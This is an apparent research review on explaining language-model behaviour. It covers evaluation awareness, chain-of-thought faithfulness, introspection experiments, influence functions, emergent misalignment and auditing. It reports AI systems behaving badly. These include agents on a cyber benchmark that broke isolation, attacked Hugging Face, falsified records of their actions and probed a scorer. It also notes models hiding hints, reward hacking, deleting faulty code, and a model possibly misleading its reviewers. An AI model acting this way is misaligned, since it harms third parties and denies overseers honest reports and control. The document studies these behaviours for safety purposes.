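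Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared 16 evaluations with real use to test whether descriptions of a model's activations can reveal an unspoken suspicion of being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced such a suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions may therefore have reflected the topic of the text rather than the model's belief about its situation.

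Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations that the researchers rewrote. But rewriting a prompt also changes the text a describer could guess from. Steering is a better control because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Adding a direction for being tested to the model's activations raised the measure in all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and subtracting the direction lowered it. These results show that the descriptions respond to the activations, but they don't show how strongly the model represents the prompt as a test.

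If the descriptions don't mention a suspicion, that is only weak evidence that the model has none. In the blackmail scenario, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model did. They could miss it even at tokens next to where the model wrote that it was being tested.

Researchers can check these descriptions with attribution graphs, which do not depend on a describer. In one case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492, but Opus 4.6 still gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before using the calculator. An attribution graph also showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model processed the question, and that these later outweighed a feature for the calculator's "ends in 92".

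## What models say about their own behaviour

A language model can also describe its own behaviour, without researchers having to decode its activations. But models learn from text in which people explain themselves, so they can write a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how they reached an answer.

A model's account of itself can be accurate without being evidence of why the model acted. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned to say so in training, not because it inspected its own architecture. An account is evidence of why a model acted only if a different cause would have produced a different account. Researchers can test this by changing the cause and checking whether the account changes too.

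How to test a model's account of its own behaviour depends on the kind of account. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can shape it, because the model takes its own earlier text as input. An explanation requested after the answer cannot have shaped it. A report about an internal state describes activations, which may leave no trace in the text.

### Hints that change the answer

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

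Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. With an added sentence stating that a professor believes the answer is C, it answers C. If its reasoning argues for C purely on chemical grounds, the account is unfaithful, however good the chemistry sounds. The faithfulness rate is

(influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hints to save space. Chen and colleagues also studied models that learned to exploit such hints for reward during reinforcement learning, and found that they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

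Although these rates are low, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than models without reasoning training. The rate also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Text hints moved about a third of the answers to the suggested option, which was always wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

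DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% in the first study. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The higher rates in 2026 are therefore not good evidence that newer models are more faithful.

Young also scored the same answers with a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and passed it to a panel of three language models only if it found none. In the other method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged in every case whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

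| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

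Models nearly always mentioned the expert, but in many cases Claude Sonnet 4 did not classify their reasoning as relying on the expert's opinion. A model can mention that a professor favours C, then appear to work out the answer independently and arrive at C. Whether this counts as faithful depends partly on the definition used, which also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the second method, at 98.9%, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's classifications, at 68.3%.

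A model may also switch between two answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. The model then has no influence from the hint to acknowledge, so counting these cases as unfaithful makes it look less faithful than it is.

Young concludes that training method and model family predict faithfulness better than size does. He found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness, but the evidence about families is weak because most families in the study have only one model, and the two DeepSeek models differ by 15 percentage points in faithfulness.

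Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the models might have given short answers because they only had to select one of four options.

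### When the model needs its reasoning text

Some researchers object that hint experiments test reasoning text on tasks where it matters least, because a model can copy a suggested option without writing out any reasoning. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps the model can take before it writes the next token. If a long calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them again. The text is then part of the computation, so a reader can learn more from it.

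Researchers can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by altering the text. Young describes earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably from task to task, so a low score on multiple-choice hints may be weak evidence of whether a model needs its reasoning for a problem that takes many steps.

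By the same argument, a complicated plan to cheat should be harder to leave out of the written reasoning than the influence of a hint. Monitoring that reasoning has caught some cheating. Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* mentions models whose reasoning revealed that they had deleted faulty code instead of fixing it.

Even reasoning that a model needs to write out can be hard to interpret. Young cites evidence that models can hide information in reasoning that looks ordinary to a human reader. A model may also write out its calculations without stating what they are for. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can use the reasoning to detect the behaviour that matters. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

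### Explanations after the answer

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, but its attribution graph showed a different method. Carrying is a correct way to add and is common in textbooks. The model had learned both to add and to explain addition, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match the method it used.

An explanation can also be partly true. Lindsey showed this with a feature that lets users write part of Claude's reply. He gave the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

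He repeated the test but added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often. In one example it claimed the word was intentional and invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the vector after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model's answer about whether the word was intentional therefore depended on an earlier internal state.

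### Asking a model about a planted state

In this research, introspection means that a model uses its own internal state to report on that state. A conversation alone cannot show whether a model is introspecting, because nobody knows the right answer. Lindsey solved this problem by planting a known state in the model, a method he calls concept injection.

He obtained a vector for a word by recording a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, he added the vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the answer.

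Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, Claude's production models never claimed to detect one. In this setting, a report of an injected thought is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial is only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contained an injection and the model reported 20% of them, a denial would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

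In the successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from the concept's odd appearance in its own output.

The vectors might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey therefore injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The vector for a word might also make the model more likely to talk about that word, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a chance to do so. In another control, he told the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate hardly changed, at 18% of 50 trials.

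The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

### Noticing a change and knowing what it is

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect in open models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes one replication that used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a suitable prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model acted in the assistant role shaped by its post-training. This fits Lindsey's finding that models without post-training did no better on the task than their false-alarm rates would predict.

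Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can notice an anomaly when a concept is injected, but cannot reliably identify the concept. When the models guess wrongly, they tend to name common, concrete things such as an apple. They also need fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept.

Some of Lindsey's results suggest the same thing. The model detected injections of a negated concept vector, which has no obvious meaning, about as well as injections of the original vector, but the words it then named followed no pattern. "Apple" was also one of the most common false reports from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals.

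Small models may not even detect injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection raised the logit for "yes" regardless of the question, which fully explained the apparent detection. Lindsey's control questions make this explanation unlikely for Claude, and *IFT* acknowledges that larger models may not have this problem.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) removed a more direct route from the vector to the answer by injecting a concept during an earlier part of the conversation and stopping before the model was asked about it. Only the stored keys and values from the earlier tokens could carry the information forward. By default, the injection had a negligible effect on the answer. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access this stored information, the model reported 39.9% of injections, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. This was the most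 favourable of several documents, and a poetic one made the model less likely to report an injection.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models can detect injections but questions what this ability amounts to. A model might represent the fact that it is in an unusual state, or it might only be sensitive to irregularity and report it, as a spellchecker flags a strange word without representing anything about itself. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate that models represent their own state as unusual.

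A model that can only detect anomalies could not report the usual causes of its answers, because those causes are not anomalies.

Training can improve models' reports about themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that a Qwen2.5-32B model detected 95.5% of injections without false positives after one team fine-tuned it. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to name injected concepts, including ones it had not seen during training. But fine-tuning may create a new mechanism for this task, so these results do not show that models can introspect without this training.

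### Explaining an incident from its records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber tasks, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Nobody had planted a hint or a concept, so investigators had to work out the cause from what the agents wrote and did.

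Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their two main sources, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw chains of thought.

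METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours of starting the board, they could generate the codes that were supposed to prove success, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained by the intended method. Information about the scorer might have solved this problem in a way that more answers could not.

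The agents' reasoning supports this interpretation. METR had AI agents label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labelling agents found interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. A transcript could have several labels, so these counts hardly separate the two motives. When the labelling agents had to choose one main motive, they chose the scorer for around 60% of transcripts and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and found the two motives often hard to tell apart.

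The agents' position is stronger evidence than the counts, because it explains why they kept looking for information when they already had the codes. The message board is a different kind of evidence. Agents wrote the messages to coordinate their work, and others acted on them, so the messages helped produce the attack.

The chains of thought also reveal a false belief that the actions alone could not. The agents discussed at length a check they were trying to defeat, but OpenAI had never implemented it. Their behaviour makes sense only if they believed the check existed.

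The agents were often open in their reasoning about breaking the rules. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it". They tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. METR suggests that because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, the models may have learned to write them without regard to whether a scorer would read them. If so, models trained differently might be less candid.

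METR estimates that its records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and at least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of actions. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. The transcripts were far too long for the three people reviewing them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the reviewers.

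This affects negative findings most. Scans of the transcripts found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to hide their activity from people. The agents may have seldom considered hiding it, they may have considered it without writing it down, or the scans may have missed the signs.

The investigators could not run a controlled experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. They could not, for example, tell fresh copies that the scorer would ignore their transcripts and see whether the copies still joined the attack. The stated reasons fit the behaviour well, but without such a test, nobody has confirmed that removing those reasons would have prevented it.

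The records also cannot show why the models were willing to act on these reasons. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour.

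## Evidence from training and training data

Researchers have to study the training process and the data to explain how a network acquired its mechanisms. The most general puzzle is why training produces useful mechanisms at all, because gradient descent only lowers the loss on the training examples, and a network could do that by memorising them.

### Networks that can memorise but generalise anyway

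Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image networks are too limited to memorise their training data. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and a network with about 1.6 million weights. After training on the real labels, the network classified all the training pictures and 85.75% of new ones correctly. They then gave every training picture a random label. With the same settings, the network again got all the training pictures right, but only 9.78% of new ones, which is no better than guessing. It could also learn labels for pictures made of random pixels.

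Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of generalisation, does not explain these results. It is based on the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is low compared with the number of examples, every function in the class will probably do about as well on new data as on the training data. This guarantee does not cover networks that can fit random labels, because their capacity is too high. Gradient descent also reached functions that fit pure noise in these experiments, so the problem is not solved by assuming that it reaches only a small, simple part of the class.

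Regularisation, which discourages complex solutions during training, was not the main reason either. Weight decay and random cropping raised accuracy on new pictures only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Later work made the puzzle harder by showing that the error on new data can fall as a model grows, rise near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, and then fall again, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

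### A preference for simple functions

The most popular explanation is that training favours simple functions among the many that fit the data. Theorists can prove such a preference for linear models. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which requires w₁ + w₂ = 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit. If gradient descent starts at (0, 0), each step changes both weights equally, so it ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though the training objective doesn't reward small weights. Theorists have also linked small weights to simplicity in deeper networks. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) cites a proof by Jacot that relates the size of a network's weights to the size of a binary circuit.

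Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, experimentally varied the preference for simple functions. Their networks learned functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 output bits, and its complexity K is roughly the length of that list after compression. The networks were trained on 64 of the outputs and had to predict the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training outputs, and a function picked at random from these does no better than chance on the rest.

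A network with random weights is far more likely to compute a particular simple function than a particular complex one, but there are far more complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. In one group of networks that Mingard and colleagues tested, these two effects nearly cancelled, so simple and complex functions were about equally likely overall. For a second group, the researchers drew the initial weights from a wider range, which weakened the preference for simple functions so much that complex ones dominated. Both groups learned the 64 training outputs perfectly. The second group made considerably more mistakes on the other 64 when the target function was simple, but both groups did poorly when it was very complex.

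The wider range may have affected training in other ways. Still, this evidence is better than that from earlier studies, because they could not vary the preference much. It also shows that a preference for simplicity helps only when the data are simple.

Wilson (2025) thinks this largely solves the puzzle. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, he argues that a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions should generalise, and that long-standing mathematical bounds describe this rigorously. Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, whereas the new explanation concerns the simplicity of one function, and how simple a function is depends on how it is described. For example, each curve y = sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, but the class of all such curves has infinite capacity. Bounds of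 the kind Wilson cites are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under a description chosen in advance, which is an assumption about the data.

This objection leaves the explanation incomplete but does not refute it. Researchers still have to explain why photographs and text are regular in the particular ways that networks favour. Mingard and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that there was no consensus on why large networks generalise.

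### Flat regions of the loss

Another explanation is based on the shape of the loss landscape, which has one dimension for each weight. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In a network with N weights, a minimum twice as wide in every direction has 2ᴺ times the volume, so training should be much more likely to end there. The weights at a flat minimum can also be specified less precisely, which takes less information, so flatness may be a form of simplicity.

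One difficulty is that flatness depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the function unchanged but can change the measured flatness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) notes that flat minima again tend to generalise well under newer measures that correct for this rescaling, but argues against preferring flatness in every case. Theoretical support is also limited. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), a bound that covers all minima of a given flatness becomes useless if the flatness threshold is too loose.

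Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found a clear counterexample to the idea that flatter solutions generalise better. They trained networks on all or part of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared the solutions in the loss landscape of a small subset of the data. To estimate the volume around each solution, they moved the weights in 500 random directions and measured how far they could go before the loss reached 0.1. The networks trained only on the small subset had the largest volumes but generalised very poorly. Networks trained on more data also fitted the subset, and they generalised much better despite having much smaller volumes. The same pattern held for CIFAR-10. During grokking, networks moved steadily from flat solutions to sharp ones.

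Volume can help explain which solution gradient descent finds, but not why that solution is good. More data helps because it shrinks the volume of the large, poor solutions faster than that of the better ones. There are exceptions in modular arithmetic and one artificial classification task, where the solutions that training found had less volume than those from larger datasets.

### The local learning coefficient

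Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more exact measure than flatness. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights around a solution whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) presents as a measure of complexity. A low λ means that a lot of volume remains even when little extra loss is acceptable.

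With one weight and a loss of w², the loss stays below ε for weights between −√ε and √ε. The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. A loss of w⁴ is flatter at the bottom and gives a λ of ¼. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁² and the second weight has no effect, λ is ½ again. In simple cases, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss, but a weight that the loss constrains only loosely, as w⁴ does, adds less than ½. Rescaling a weight changes c but not λ.

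In a neural network, many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so λ can be much lower than half the number of weights. The theory uses it to compare regions of weights by a quantity called the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss at the solution. A Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to all possible weights and updates them as data arrive, favours the region with the lowest F. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.05 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 169 and 395, so the simple solution wins. With 100,000 examples they are about 10,115 and 5,576, and the complex one wins. The learner switches at about 7,100 examples.

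The theory therefore predicts that learning happens in stages, with abrupt changes from one kind of solution to another. But gradient descent is not Bayesian, and it usually uses a fixed dataset. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) treats training as if it were Bayesian and tests the predictions on real networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) states that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its link to gradient descent in transformers is still a conjecture.

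The most important evidence for that link comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). It used estimates of λ, made by sampling weights close to the current ones, to divide training into stages. It did this for language models and for transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, and tracked the models' behaviour and internal structure separately. Barez and colleagues report that the estimates change direction when recognisable developments occur, such as the formation of new structures.

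Researchers can track λ without first working out what the network has learned, which they had to do for the circular addition algorithm. But λ is one number for a whole solution, so researchers cannot tell from it which mechanism has changed. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have so far matched changes in λ to known events only after training, and have not predicted a transition before it occurred.

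Barez and colleagues describe a method for forecasting whether a model will gain an ability. Fine-tuning small models on a task makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models than usual. Researchers could use the size of this shift to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a scientific theory of training is emerging, although they call present understanding primitive. They expect the theory to resemble mechanics in physics and to predict coarse statistics of a network, such as its overall performance. Such a theory could explain why networks generalise, but researchers who want to explain a particular answer also need to know which training examples shaped it.

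### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight in the loss. Let θ be the trained weights, z the example, and M a quantity of interest, such as the loss on a certain answer. The influence of z on M is

−∇M(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the loss on the example, and its negative is the direction in which training on the example moves the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss on the other examples rises as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying the negative gradient by the inverse of H gives the change in the weights, and the first factor converts this into a change in M.

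Suppose a model has one parameter w and the training examples 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)². The average loss is lowest at w = 3, and H is 1. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that giving it an extra weight of 0.1 will move w by 0.3, to 3.3. The exact answer is 3.27. Removing the example corresponds to an extra weight of −⅓, for which the formula predicts w = 2, but retraining without it gives 1.5. The formula is accurate for small changes but can be well off when an example is removed, which is the case people usually want to know about.

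In large networks, training also rarely stops exactly at a minimum, and H often has no stable inverse. Barez and colleagues describe a common solution, which replaces H with a related matrix and adds a small positive number to its diagonal. Together, these steps guarantee an inverse. The result instead describes how the model would respond to the extra weight if it also had to keep its parameters and its other predictions close to their present values.

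The matrix is also far too large, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. The approximation EK-FAC treats each layer separately and summarises that layer's part of the matrix mainly with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs about two million entries instead of a trillion.

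Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence was sparse, and larger models showed more abstract connections between the training text and the output. Training text in one language also influenced output in another. But influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases. Edits to stored facts also work in only one direction. Both results suggest that models store some associations separately for each direction.

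### Do the scores predict retraining?

The most direct way to check an influence score is to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but doing this for each training example takes too much computation in a large model. Barez and colleagues report that influence estimates agree well with answers to the modified question described above, which does not require full retraining. That agreement supports the calculation, but it is weaker evidence about what retraining would do.

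Datamodels rely more directly on retraining. This method trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts a model's output based on which examples it was trained on. TRAK approximates the network as a linear model, compresses its gradients and averages over a few trained models. Its scores are about as good as those from datamodels and take much less computation. TracIn avoids the Hessian by comparing the gradients of training and test examples at checkpoints saved during training. The score is positive if a step on the training example would also lower the loss on the test example.

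Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed fine-tuning that may not have converged and errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. Most fundamentally, they objected that a model's parameters can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour. A high influence score can therefore be a good reason to test whether a training example caused an output, but it is risky to treat the score as proof.

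Newer methods address parts of the problem. Barez and colleagues describe two from 2025. ASTRA uses EK-FAC as the starting point for a more accurate calculation, and distributional attribution estimates how the data affect the whole range of outputs from repeated training runs. Concept Influence (2026) traces a concept inside the model, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, to the training data instead of tracing a single output. Approximation errors, differences between training runs and heavy computation remain problems for large models.

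### Matching text and changing the data

OLMoTrace performs a simpler task than influence functions. It finds the longest stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in the training text. It can search trillions of tokens because its index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows, so finding a phrase among a trillion entries takes only about 40 steps. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the phrase "performing at a young age and gained" in a model's biography of Celine Dion also appeared in the training data.

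A match does not show that the model learned the phrase from that document, since it could have learned it from many others or composed a common phrase itself. Influence functions can link an output to training text even when no phrase matches. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translated an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training text was about a pop star, but it alternated English and Chinese sentences.

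Retraining a model is practical when researchers want to test the effect of a whole category of data. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project that removed text related to dangerous biological knowledge before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. This is much stronger evidence than a score because it compares models that were actually trained on different data.

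Removing data can change what a model learns from the rest. In one experiment, deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of the personal information that remained. The effect of an example depends on what else is in the data, so adding up the influence scores of individual examples may not predict the effect of removing the whole group.

### From insecure code to a persona

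Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case in which researchers have linked training data to an internal mechanism and then to behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes models praising dictators and recommending crimes after training on 6,000 examples of flawed code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports misaligned response rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

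When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code, not just from its flaws. Fine-tuning on code of any kind could also be a cause. To test this, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared insecure code with matched secure code in four model families. It used eight open-ended questions with 30 answers each and found that alignment scores fell after training on insecure code in all four families.

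In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the mechanism by using a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They found several features that correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, with other kinds of data and in models without safety training, so a loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

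This may explain why narrow training has such a broad effect. If a model already represents a malicious character, strengthening that representation makes both insecure code and malicious answers to other questions more likely. Insecure code written for a security course is weaker evidence of malice, so training on it would strengthen the representation less.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this explanation on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, the model had a small set of directions that four unrelated kinds of harmful data shared. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. The removal result is particularly important because adding the directions would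 not, by itself, show that fine-tuning works through them. Removing the same directions from the weight updates had no effect, presumably because other changes to the weights could still activate the persona.

These results come from one model, and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes the effect in Qwen2.5 as dependent on the fine-tuning method. It also reports related work in which removing selected directions during fine-tuning on insecure code reduced misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a Mistral model. The researchers tested the models without removing these directions, so the intervention had changed what the models learned rather than just hiding the behaviour.

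Researchers can also use persona directions before training begins. Barez and colleagues describe a method that measures how strongly training examples align with the direction for a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and flags the examples likely to induce that trait. This is a prediction, unlike most of the evidence about stages of learning.

The origin of the persona features is less clear. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

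Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did, so both the form and the subject of the data matter. A model may learn about villains from stories without learning to answer users as a villain. The experiment does not rule out the stories as the source of the features, because the models had already finished pretraining when they were fine-tuned. Removing such stories before pretraining, as Deep Ignorance did with biological knowledge, would be a more direct test.

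## How explanations are tested, and where they fail

Researchers usually test an explanation of a large network by checking its consequences, because nobody knows the true mechanism to compare it with. A good explanation should help predict what the model will do on new inputs and what will happen if researchers change its activations. It should also do better than a simpler method, and other teams should get the same result when they repeat the analysis.

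### Standards for an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose a framework for such tests with five dimensions.

| Dimension | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | How closely a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive a new random seed, different settings or a reworded prompt |
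| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people predict the model or fix its errors better with the explanation than without it |

Two of the measures of causal validity are

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit) / (full performance)

sufficiency = (performance of the circuit alone) / (full performance)

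Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, 30% after researchers remove a circuit, and 72% when only the circuit is active. The circuit's necessity is 1 − 30/90, or 0.67, and its sufficiency is 72/90, or 0.8. These scores depend on the task. If every question has two options, guessing gets 50% right, so a circuit whose removal reduces the model to guessing has a necessity of only 0.44. Under the framework, researchers therefore also remove random components of the same size and compare the drops in accuracy.

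Barez and colleagues complain that many studies report selected examples and leave out comparisons with simple alternatives. Such comparisons have already weakened some results. For example, features of random networks proved about as easy to describe as those of trained ones, and prompting beat steering on AxBench. Any pass mark the framework sets is partly arbitrary, and running all its tests on a large model may take too much computation.

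### Audits with a known answer

To test whether a method leads to the right conclusion, researchers need a model for which they already know the answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues created one by training a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the scorer did not intend. Four teams who did not know the objective then audited the model, and three discovered it.

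The teams used different techniques, so the game partly tested their tools. But with four teams and one model, it is hard to separate the quality of a tool from the skill of the people using it. The same people also can't replay the game, because they now know the answer.

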